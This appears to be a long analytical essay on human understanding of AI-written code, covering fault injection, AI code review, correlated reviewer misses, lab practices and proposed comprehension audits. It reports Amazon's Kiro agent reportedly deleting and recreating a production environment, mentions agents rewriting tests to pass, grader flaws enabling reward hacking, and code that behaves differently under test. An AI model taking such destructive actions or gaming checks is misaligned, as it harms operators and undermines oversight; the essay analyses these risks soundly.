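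A team can use fault injection to test how its system handles problems at the bank before they occur. Engineers deliberately slow down, disconnect or stop parts of the system and observe what happens, usually in a copy of it or with a small share of real traffic. The table shows what the shop would find if it delayed the bank's charges while the handler's wait was 12 seconds.

| Time the bank needs | What the workers report | Charges per order |
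|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | One success | 1 |
| 20 seconds | One success, after a second try | 1 |
| 35 seconds | Two successes | 2 |
| 40 seconds | Two failures | 2 |

An engineer who tested only delays of 5 and 20 seconds would conclude that the system copes well with a slow bank. At 40 seconds, both workers give up before the bank answers, but the bank still completes both charges. A test that checked only the workers' reports would show a failed order but miss that the customer had paid twice.

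Fault injection can also create situations that rarely happen by chance. A worker seldom crashes in the moment between the bank taking the money and the worker confirming the order, but an engineer can stop it at that point. As with mutation testing, the team learns only about the faults it introduces. If each of 400 components can be slow, crash or lose a message, there are 1,200 single faults, which a program could try one by one. There are about 720,000 pairs of faults, so someone who understands how the components depend on each other has to choose which are worth trying.

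Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder still to find. In 2015, American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. Repeating the test would not have exposed this. Code can also behave normally until it meets a particular date or customer number. The rule of three doesn't cover conditions that never occurred during the runs, and someone hiding a fault would choose such conditions. Reading the code gives a team at least a chance of noticing an odd condition, so observation is a poor substitute when the team has reason to distrust the author.

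### An outage with a disputed cause

An outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows how hard it can be to agree on what went wrong even after the effects are visible. The Standard, summarising a Financial Times report based on accounts from people familiar with the matter, says a system used by customers was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper counted this as one of at least two outages that month involving Amazon's AI tools.

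In February 2026, AWS confirmed to Reuters that there had been an outage but said it affected only one service, which customers use to manage their costs. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder adds that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, and said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

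Both explanations can be true, since a tool can choose a destructive action that access controls wrongly allow. Neither account settles how much each cause contributed. Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. One incident also can't show whether agents cause more outages than people do.

The Financial Times describes an action on a running system, which a code review might not have covered. Staged release would have helped only if the tool had to try its action on a small part of the system first. Whichever explanation is right, a role without permission to delete the environment would probably have prevented the outage the newspaper described. To set such limits, someone needs to know which actions the system cannot quickly recover from, but doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

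## Leaving the reading to other AI systems

Even when a team limits what an agent may do and checks how the system behaves, someone would normally read the code before merging it. Many teams now give that job to another model. By April 2026, AI reviewed most pull requests at the company studied by He and colleagues. Some developers would have people stop reading code altogether. Whether a team can do without human reading depends on how many faults AI reviewers miss, whether different reviewers miss the same ones, and which tasks require people to understand the code themselves.

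### The case for reading less

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, uses AI agents to build software. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) quote one of StrongDM's instructions to the agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made human review optional rather than banning it.

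*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper without new data, argues for something close to StrongDM's rule. People review code to find defects, enforce a common style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. Monperrus thinks agents can do all of this at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history at any hour, then write and test a fix.

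Monperrus is especially critical of the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. Reviewers have difficulty finding subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve the change because the tests pass, and the review queue still grows as agents get faster. He would have independent agents review every change and call in a person only when they are uncertain or when the change is high-risk, introduces a new architecture or affects code for which a named person is legally accountable.

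Much of Monperrus's evidence that agents are capable enough comes from a benchmark in which they repair faults that users have already reported, which is a different task from finding unreported ones. An agent told that some customers of the invented shop pay twice might quickly correct the key generator, even if it had earlier approved the longer wait that exposed the problem. Monperrus also proposes that agents pass on knowledge by writing explanations when code is merged. This is doubtful too, because in the comprehension experiments, people who received code and explanations from an agent often understood less than those who wrote the code. He does see a risk in losing informal conversations between colleagues, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

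The engineer Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, accepts that people lose understanding and asks what they get in return. Families take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and startups knowingly write untidy code to reach customers sooner. Financiers call this leverage, because it increases both gains and losses. A team could likewise choose to understand less of its code in exchange for speed, which seems sensible for a prototype it will discard in a month.

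Unlike a financial borrower, a team may not know how much comprehension debt it has. Osmani points out that this debt can build up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine, without anyone deciding to take it on, and that the usual measures of a team's output do not show it. A team that wants to use the debt as leverage needs a way to estimate it.

### Whether an agent is like a compiler

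Haldar also argues from the history of programming, in which each new layer has let people forget the one below. Few programmers read the machine instructions a compiler produces, and nobody keeps the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind while writing an app. For Haldar, understanding a system means knowing the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand. If agents are the next layer, people could read specifications and ignore the code.

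Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because the programming language's definition fixes what a valid program does, and the compiler must preserve that behavior. It may reorder or remove steps as long as the results stay the same. Some languages leave a few cases undefined, but `total >= 50` is true for a total of exactly 50 with any compiler. Programmers can therefore work out what a program will do from the code they wrote.

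A request in English usually leaves choices to the agent. Suppose the shop asks for free delivery on orders of £50 or more. The agent still has to decide:

- whether the £50 applies before or after a discount;
- whether the part of an order paid for with a gift voucher counts;
- whether a customer who returns half the order then owes the delivery charge.

With two possible answers to each of the three questions, eight different programs satisfy the request. A compiler has to preserve the behaviour of the program it receives, whereas an agent has to choose one of the eight and may choose another next time. If the shop kept only the request and asked an agent to rebuild the code for every release, some customers' bills could change although nobody had changed the request.

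Osmani similarly notes that two engineers given the same specification will build systems that behave differently in many visible ways, and many of these differences eventually matter to users. The shop could settle more choices with a longer specification, but one detailed enough to settle everything is, as he puts it, more or less the program in a language that cannot run. People would then have to read the specification as carefully as code.

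Compilers make mistakes too. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown faults in C compilers. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Each program had only one correct result, so any disagreement exposed a fault. By contrast, if two agents write different programs for the delivery request, both may be right. The shop can use the differences to see which choices it left open, but someone still has to make those choices.

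Haldar agrees that agents are not compilers yet and that in most cases a team cannot throw the code away and regenerate it with confidence, but he believes that for some kinds of application it already can. Willison's example of code whose details may not matter is a feature that fetches data from a database and outputs it in a standard format. Anyone can try it and make a good guess at how it works. But trying the shop's payment handler on an ordinary day would not reveal what happens when the bank is slow. The comparison with compilers therefore works best for programs whose important choices are all visible in use.

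### What people need their understanding for

Osmani relies heavily on automated checks but thinks they aren't enough. Tests that covered everything a user can observe would often be more complicated than the program. He says nobody writes a test, for example, to confirm that a dragged item doesn't become completely transparent. Agents may also change a program and then update hundreds of tests to match. The tests will pass, but someone who knows what the program should do has to judge whether the updates were right.

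These objections apply to relying on tests and specifications. A model that reads the code change might detect that dragged items become transparent, so this part of Osmani's argument could weaken as AI reviewers improve.

The programmer Geoffrey Litt gives a reason for people to understand code that would still apply if AI reviewers were perfect. In a talk that Willison summarised in July 2026, Litt told programmers to "understand to participate", because people need a rich set of concepts about a project to think creatively about what to do next. At the shop, someone who knows that a key can make repeated requests harmless might suggest letting customers retry a failed payment themselves. A colleague without that concept could only accept or reject the agent's proposals. This is a good argument for understanding a system's main mechanisms and their purposes, but much of the code could remain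 unread without affecting anyone's ability to take part.

Mario Zechner, who created a framework for building agents, recommends stricter limits. In a post that Willison quotes, he tells programmers to generate no more code in a day than they can review, and to write the architecture and interfaces by hand. Willison agrees that programmers need more discipline but doubts that writing by hand is the best way to get it.

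Haldar adds an argument from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to deal with rare emergencies, for which they no longer get enough practice. Programmers who supervise agents similarly have to catch occasional failures while doing less of the work that used to teach them the system. Relying on people only in exceptional cases, as Monperrus proposes, is therefore risky unless they keep in practice.

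### Human review of selected concerns

Many developers have already moved towards a middle position, in which people review some aspects of a change and leave others to AI. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those asked to compare their reviewing with how it was before AI-assisted coding, 71% said it had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The practice they rated most helpful was having the author or an AI tool check a change before a colleague reviews it.

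Of the respondents, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their own reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. But people who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, possibly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it. These are opinions from one company, and the researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

The shift also weakens people's understanding in some ways. Among respondents, 62% said that reviewing felt less like an opportunity to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee was reluctant to let his review agent run on its own because reading changes was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

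*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies what practitioners write about the subject in blogs and on Reddit. A model labelled the claims in a sample of 3,100 documents, and the researchers used them to build a theory of how AI affects review. They propose that requiring human approval only for important changes shortens waiting times, while requiring it for every change lengthens them. They also propose that attention to intent and architecture can increase comprehension debt even when reviewers are thorough, because they never learn how the code works. One practitioner wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." The researchers present their propositions as hypotheses for others to test.

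Any such policy also needs a way to identify the important changes. A tool that sorts changes by size would classify the shop's longer wait as routine.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' collection claims that CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, catches about 82% of planted bugs with a false-positive rate of 15%. The researchers did not check this claim, and planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones. It is also unclear whether 15% is the share of warnings that are wrong or the share of bug-free changes that get a warning. Suppose CodeRabbit reviews 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain one bug each. It would catch 41 of the bugs. Under the first definition, it would also raise about 7 false alarms. Under the second, it would raise about 140, and fewer than one warning in four would be correct. A team should ask which definition applies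 before buying such a tool.

False alarms matter because people stop paying attention. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people ignored them. Another said that some comments sounded plausible but made no sense, and that some code authors introduced new problems by following them.

The table shows the percentage of surveyed developers who said they encountered each problem with AI review at least half the time.

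| Problem with AI review | Respondents |
|---|---|
| It did not catch all the important issues | 54% |
| It made trivial complaints | 42% |
| Its comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| It lacked unwritten knowledge about the project | 32% |
| It lacked code or documents from outside the pull request | 28% |

These are shares of respondents, so they do not show what proportion of faults the tools missed. Human reviewers also rarely catch everything, and the survey did not ask the same questions about them.

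The last two problems in the table make faults that span components particularly hard to find. Practitioners disagree about how well AI review handles such faults. One source in Agarwal and colleagues' collection praises CodeRabbit's cross-file analysis for finding injection vulnerabilities, which let attackers insert commands into data. Another complains that automated review misses faults that appear only under load. Both may be right, because a tool can follow data from file to file, but a fault such as the double charge also depends on how slowly the bank responds.

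An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study described an AI-written repair that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. In the programmer Armin Ronacher's opinion, current models write code that is "too local in its reasoning" and avoid strong invariants. If they review code the same way, they would tend to approve a change that makes sense in its own file. Agents' difficulty in comparing disguised code suggests that they might review this way.

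Adding a human reviewer after the AI review may help less than expected. In a controlled experiment, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review programs with or without a review written by a model. Those who started from the model's review tended to focus on the parts of the code it commented on. They found more minor faults than the others, but they did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

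### Reviewers who miss the same faults

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a team can add another. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 4% of faults get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% get through and the second reviewer has added nothing. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *p*, the share that both miss is

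*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they coincide. With a miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, 12% of faults get through.

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that of 1,000 faults, 800 lie within one component and 200 span several. Each reviewer misses 10% of the single-component faults and 60% of those that span several, which is 20% overall. The table assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent within each kind of fault.

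| Kind of fault | Total | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one component | 800 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Across components | 200 | 120 | 72 | 43 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 44 |

If the reviewers' misses were completely independent, 40 faults would remain after two reviewers and 8 after three. With these invented rates, 44 remain after three, and all but one span components. Each extra reviewer reduces the number of faults left, but mostly by catching the ones that are easier to find.

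Human programmers also make errors that coincide. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases. Most of the programs rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

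Models may have even more in common, including training data and sometimes weights. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of fault that models in its own family tend to write. He proposes having several agents review each change, potentially with different models and instructions, and merging it only if they all agree. This catches more faults but also rejects more good changes. If two independent agents each wrongly object to 15% of good changes, at least one will object to about 28% of them (1 − 0.85²).

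In Newman and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents had used or seen others use several agents or repeated passes on one pull request, and they rated this highly for improving AI review. Some interviewees said the agents sometimes caught the same issues. Two independent reviewers who each find 80% of faults would both find 64% of them, so this overlap doesn't prove that the agents have the same blind spots. To find out whether they do, a team has to compare the faults each agent misses.

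A team can test whether two AI reviewers make independent errors by planting faults in the code, some of which should span components. Suppose each reviewer examines the same 100 planted faults and misses 20. If they miss about 4 in common, their errors look independent. If they miss 15 in common, the pair is not much better than one reviewer. The result applies only to the kinds of fault the team planted.

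Using different models will not help if they all receive the same misleading information. The agent that lengthened the shop's wait correctly explained that the bank is slow at the end of the month. A second model that starts from this explanation might also check only whether 12 seconds is long enough for the bank. The team could give the second model the code and the system's invariants first, and the first agent's explanation later.

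Human reviewers are not always independent of the agent either. In the public GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests. The comparable figure for human-authored pull requests was 21.5%. That developer may know the task well, but may also have caused a fault in the code by giving the agent mistaken instructions.

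### What AI laboratories say about reading their own code

AI companies face the same choice with the code they use to build new models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people could not review code as fast as Claude writes it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an employee from that report as saying that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

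By June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had not written code by hand for eight months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). In July, he published a list of steps by which organisations adopt AI and wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive, and people intervene only in exceptional cases. At step 4, people set the aims and hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check on whether anyone understands the results.

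Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. Anthropic defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. That person could do this by looking only at the results. In an Anthropic staff survey, engineers and researchers said they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn about the codebase. Asking a model can be efficient, but a person who relies on Claude's account of the code will find it harder to notice when Claude has misunderstood something.

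Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers who describe a similar dependence. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code, and that people were becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. A researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of the model Astra read or use the first copy's output. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's impressions can't show how common this is at OpenAI, but the statements are unlikely to be advertising, because neither makes the company look good.

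Unread code can have longer-lasting effects when it trains a model. The shop can correct its key generator and refund the customers who paid twice. But if a program that grades a model's answers during training mistakenly awards full marks whenever grading crashes, the model may learn to produce answers that cause crashes. Correcting the program stops it from rewarding such answers but does not remove what the model has already learned. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws carried into a trained model are expensive to correct, because the company has to retrain the model, and may be impossible to detect. If the flawed model helps write or review the code that trains its successor, it could pass the problem on.

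For this reason, they reject AI review as a substitute for human understanding until it has been shown to be adequate. They cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and argue that approval is meaningless if the person does not understand what they are approving. Others openly aim to automate AI research completely. One is the startup Recursive, which describes automated reviews that look for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the company acknowledges that achieving safety is still an open research problem.

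Human review has not met that standard of proof either, since even careful readers miss many defects. But someone who understands how the grading program works can check it without relying on a model that the program helped train.

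## Testing whether the responsible people understand the system

A team can find out whether anyone understands an important program well enough to check it by asking the people responsible to explain it, or to diagnose a fault in it, without an agent's help. Approval records don't show whether anyone has that understanding. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed accounts in which practitioners described gaps in understanding that surfaced when someone had to change or explain the code. A test can reveal such gaps before a customer complains.

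### How a comprehension audit would work

In a comprehension audit, people explain their own work to an independent auditor. Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for companies that build the most advanced AI models. The auditor examines one contribution at a time. A contribution is a piece of research or development that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and it may consist of hundreds of commits in many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it agents did.

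The auditors would ideally come from outside the company, match its staff in expertise, and have months of access to its code and plans. They would choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, new, or show warning signs such as a drop in review comments. They would prepare without telling the contributors. If the records already showed good understanding or low risk, they could write a short report instead of holding a meeting, but they could not skip contributions they drew at random.

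The company proposes who will attend. The auditors compare this list with the history of the work and can summon anyone else who had a material role. The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and is held too soon for people to fill gaps in their knowledge. Contributors may use tools, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned later, because the auditors want to know what they understood at the time.

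The contributors need to know some subjects better than others:

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, the behaviour of the code, and the process behind decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of trained models, which nobody has to understand better than the industry does |

To pass, the team needs at least one person who can adequately answer each question that requires deep understanding, and at least one who has given due thought to each question that requires familiarity. Different people can cover different questions. The team passes conditionally, with a deadline for closing the gaps, if they are in less important areas or if the knowledge was lost when a colleague left. The team fails if it has a serious gap in an important area.

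After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, including for internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors verify that the gap is closed. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. The contributors or their managers can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that appealing doesn't give anyone extra time to study. The pause normally continues during the appeal.

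A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Managers may not discipline individuals for a failed audit or count it against them in performance reviews.

### Two fictional audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which a model wrote and they edited. In one, a team of five has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and every pull request was reviewed. An auditor asks the team leader what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader answers that the program excludes it. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead replaces the run's missing measurements with the median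 of the completed runs. A broken run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails despite its good answers about the architecture.

In the other case, an engineer got a strange result on a benchmark, repeated the test with a different random seed on a different machine, and reported only the second result. This was poor science, because the second run did not explain the first result. But the engineer can say which causes seemed possible, what the second run checked and why the investigation stopped there. The auditors pass the team and recommend more rigorous error analysis. A pass therefore means that people understand what they did, even if they did it badly.

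### What a trial would cost

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors who would have no power to halt work. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly 7 per audit), not counting staff time to set it up. The auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, and the grading rules would count as clear enough if the auditors agreed on at least 90% of the ratings.

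If the pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work very well, or the auditors might be unable to detect ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not show which explanation was right. A rehearsal might help. The auditors would question some people who had spent only an hour with the documentation, without being told who they were. If those people also passed, the questions would be too easy.

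### Whether there is a measurable minimum

Any such test needs a pass mark. *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least understanding a person in a particular role needs to oversee work done with AI. People below it can no longer judge the work, even though they can still approve it.

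The threshold combines three abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. In the invented shop, they would look like this:

- Verification: noticing that an agent has given no evidence for its claim that a longer wait is harmless.
- Reconstruction: working out under time pressure, without an AI summary, how a customer came to pay twice.
- Boundary awareness: stopping a release because nobody knows how long the bank stores its keys.

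For software, Lin and colleagues suggest testing people by having them walk through a system's invariants, diagnose a planted fault, extend code after giving their reasons, and trace the causes of a past incident. None of these tests requires someone to remember syntax or write the program by hand.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. In their account, AI makes up for what people don't know in normal conditions, so the loss of oversight stays hidden until something unusual happens. That explains why a team might notice the loss late, but it doesn't show that the loss is sudden, because a gradual loss could stay hidden just as long. They give no numerical threshold for the collapse and report no experiment that found one.

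Researchers could look for a threshold by scoring many teams on unaided tests and then giving them all the same realistic fault to diagnose. If 10% of the teams scoring just below 60 found the fault and 80% of those just above did, that would be good evidence of a threshold near 60. If success rose steadily with the score, any pass mark would be a choice about acceptable risk, though it could still be useful, as it is in a driving test.

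The minimum would also change with the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The shop could narrow that gap by teaching its engineers more or by taking away agents' permission to change payment code. People's understanding can also decline as they lose practice, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same argument about AI agents. Because both the minimum and people's understanding can change, a team would have to repeat the test.

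A team can assess its understanding without using a single score. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a register of things that people do not fully understand. For each item, they record whether they understand it not at all, only by its role, partially or fully, and whether their decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, they note the gap and proceed. If it does, they must close the gap, justify delaying that work, or not make the decision. The shop's engineers could safely approve a new time limit without knowing how the bank encrypts its messages, but not if they knew only that the queue "makes sure orders aren't lost".

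### Quizzes and other small tests

Teams that lack the resources for audits can use shorter tests. *PR Quiz*, by dkamm, describes a tool that uses a model to write a quiz about each pull request and can block the change if the reviewer fails. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool that uses Claude to write multiple-choice questions about the changed lines. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt also recommends quizzes, along with explanations and custom learning environments, to help developers keep up with agents.

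A model can write a wrong answer key. An engineer at Mergify, a company whose product manages code merges, found that some options marked wrong were also correct. The engineer now bases every question on a specific line in the company's tests and shows that line with the answer. This helps, but the line can also be wrong, as in the agent's test that expected a £5 charge on a £50 order.

The style of the answer options can also reveal the correct one. With five questions of four options each, someone guessing at random has a 1.6% chance of getting at least four right. If two options in each question are obviously wrong, the chance rises to 19%. Balepur and colleagues checked for such clues by having two students answer questions about code they had not seen. A team can do the same and discard questions that outsiders answer easily.

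Even good questions about a change may test only knowledge of the nearby code. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers can often judge maintainability from the nearby lines, but they need to understand the whole change to find functional defects. In the shop, the double charge came from a change to one number, so a quiz written from that line would hardly mention the queue.

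Asking people to predict the effects of a change can test more of their understanding if the change affects behavior outside the file it alters. Before the team runs the new version, each person writes down which components they expect to behave differently and how.

The team can also plant a fault in a copy of the system and ask someone to trace it without an agent. The person should have search tools and traces, as they would in a real incident. The team can record how long the search took and which explanations the person ruled out. According to Lin and colleagues, a team has lost the necessary understanding when it debugs only by handing the problem back to the AI.

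Counting the people who can explain each component takes even less time. In LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), Storey advises teams to put up an architecture diagram and ask for a show of hands. People may overestimate their understanding, so someone who raises a hand should sometimes have to give the explanation. If only one person raises a hand, that is a warning because that person may leave, or may not understand the component either. On one of Storey's student teams, the others relied on the member who had supervised the AI, but that student couldn't change the code without breaking something else.

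Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for these tests. LeadDev also reports on an internship programme at the software company Infobip, where former interns rated how much their skills had grown. The average gain in technical skill fell from 2.50 points in groups from before AI tools were common to 1.56 in later groups, while satisfaction with the programme rose. These are self-ratings from different years, so they don't show that AI caused the decline. Infobip now occasionally checks whether interns can solve a problem without AI, so that both intern and mentor know the intern's level.

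### Questions for a payment system

The questions below are about the invented shop after the handler's wait rose to 12 seconds. The first three test knowledge of the parts, and the other five test knowledge of the whole system.

| Question | Model answer |
|---|---|
| **Parts** | |
| What does the payment handler do if the bank never answers? | It tries three times, waits 12 seconds each time, and then sets the order aside for a clerk. |
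| When does the queue deliver an order again? | When no worker has confirmed it within 30 seconds. |
| When does the key generator create a new key? | Each time a worker receives an order. The worker uses that key for all its tries. |
| **Whole** | |
| What must be true of every order, and what could break this? | The shop charges for it at most once. A second delivery could break this, because it brings a new key and the bank treats it as a new charge. |
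| A worker crashes just after the bank has taken the money. What happens next? | After 30 seconds, the queue gives the order to another worker, which charges the customer again under a new key. |
| An agent proposes raising the queue's limit to 60 seconds. Is that enough? | No. It stops second deliveries while a healthy worker is still trying, but not after a crash. Deriving the key from the order number deals with both. |
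| A customer has paid twice, and both workers reported success. What would you check first? | The trace of that order. Two deliveries with different keys would explain the double charge. |
| If keys came from order numbers and the bank deleted them after 24 hours, what could still go wrong? | A clerk could resubmit Friday's order on Monday and charge the customer again. The clerk must first ask the bank whether the payment went through. |

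The team should keep separate scores for the parts and the whole. Someone who answered all three questions about the parts but only two of the five about the whole would score 63% overall, which might look adequate.

These questions also contain hints, since asking about a crash tells people that crashes matter. A harder test would be to show people only the pull request that raised the wait from 8 to 12 seconds and ask them what else to check before merging it. A good answer would compare the handler's new total of 36 seconds with the queue's limit.

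Someone other than the agent that wrote the code should write the model answers. If nobody can, the team has already found a gap in its understanding. The team can get the answer to the crash question by stopping a worker in a copy of the system at the moment the question describes.

### How many random audits are enough

Suppose people do not understand a share *q* of a company's contributions, and auditors examine *n* of them at random. If an audit always detects missing understanding, the chance of finding at least one case is

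1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 10% not understood and 20 audits, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%.

| Contributions not understood | Chance that 20 audits find one | Audits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | 9 |
| 10% | 88% | 22 |
| 5% | 64% | 45 |
| 1% | 18% | 230 |

Auditors will miss some gaps in understanding. If they detect 70% of gaps, the chance that 20 audits find at least one falls from 88% to 77% when people don't understand 10% of contributions, and from 18% to 13% when the figure is 1%. Twenty passes in a row are also weak evidence that people understand the system, because even if the audits were perfect, people might not understand up to about 14% of contributions, at 95% confidence.

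Random audits therefore work well for detecting a widespread loss of understanding, the main danger Bodkin and colleagues have in mind. They are unlikely to find a single badly understood component, even if it handles all the payments. A company should also rank components by possible harm and examine the most dangerous ones, whether or not the random sample includes them. It should report those results separately from the random ones, because the failure rate among components chosen for their risk is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

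### Sampling interactions as well as contributions

Auditing every contribution could still miss the shop's double charge if each audit covered only one component. Sampling makes a miss more likely. If a fault depends on two of 200 contributions, a random sample of 20 includes both only about 1% of the time, and even then the auditors would probably discuss them in separate meetings.

Bodkin and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They define a contribution by its purpose instead of its size, and their auditors ask about dependencies and how components work together. An audit that treats "taking payments" as one contribution could expose the fault. But if a company divides work by component, its contributions are likely to follow the same boundaries.

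Auditors can instead sample from the system's invariants. For the rule that each order leads to at most one charge, they would question the people responsible for all the components involved as a group. If the shop has 30 invariants and nobody understands 3 of them, a random sample of 10 has a 72% chance of including at least one of those 3. A list of invariants can also be short enough to audit completely. Auditing a different 10 each quarter covers all 30 in nine months.

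The list includes only rules that someone has thought of, so auditors should also sample some real orders from the system's traces. They can hide the trace, describe the customer's actions and ask the team to predict which components handled the order and in what sequence. Most orders are uneventful, so the sample should include extra cases with slow replies, repeated deliveries or refunds. Past incidents and changes that affected several components are also good sources of questions.

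### Cost, cramming, shared knowledge and speed

Few ordinary companies could spend 45 auditor hours on one contribution. Bodkin and colleagues expect that audits may be hard to extend beyond the leading AI laboratories, and they leave large-scale software engineering to later research. A smaller company could use an engineer from another team as the examiner. If that engineer prepared for two days and questioned four people for 90 minutes each, the audit would take about 24 hours. Someone reading 300 lines an hour could read about 7,000 lines of code in the same time. For a critical invariant, the audit seems a reasonable use of that time. But the examiner would be less independent than an outsider and might hesitate to delay a colleague's release.

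People may also rehearse their answers. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this harder, as in the fictional audit of the training program. If people properly learn the selected part of the system in the days before an audit, the company still gains someone who understands it, but the results then overstate how well people understand the parts that weren't selected. Auditors can reduce this error by checking design records from before the audit and asking people when they learned what they know.

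Knowledge of a large system is spread over many people, which is a reason to audit the whole team rather than test each engineer on everything. Storey describes a system's theory as spread over people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and increasingly AI agents. However, *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that a repository containing an answer is only a resource, and that people also need usable connections to it. If the shop's three engineers work out the double charge together during an audit, they had all the necessary facts when they approved the change but had not connected them. An auditor should record that as a gap, though a smaller one than if they could not work it out at all.

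The tests slow work down, and nobody has measured by how much. Active developers at the company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 44 pull requests a month. A five-minute quiz on each would take a developer nearly four hours a month, while quizzes on a random tenth would take about 22 minutes. Quizzing developers on every change could also make them careless. Lin and colleagues warn that prompts shown too often become a ritual. They advise using prompts selectively and treating time spent on understanding as good work.

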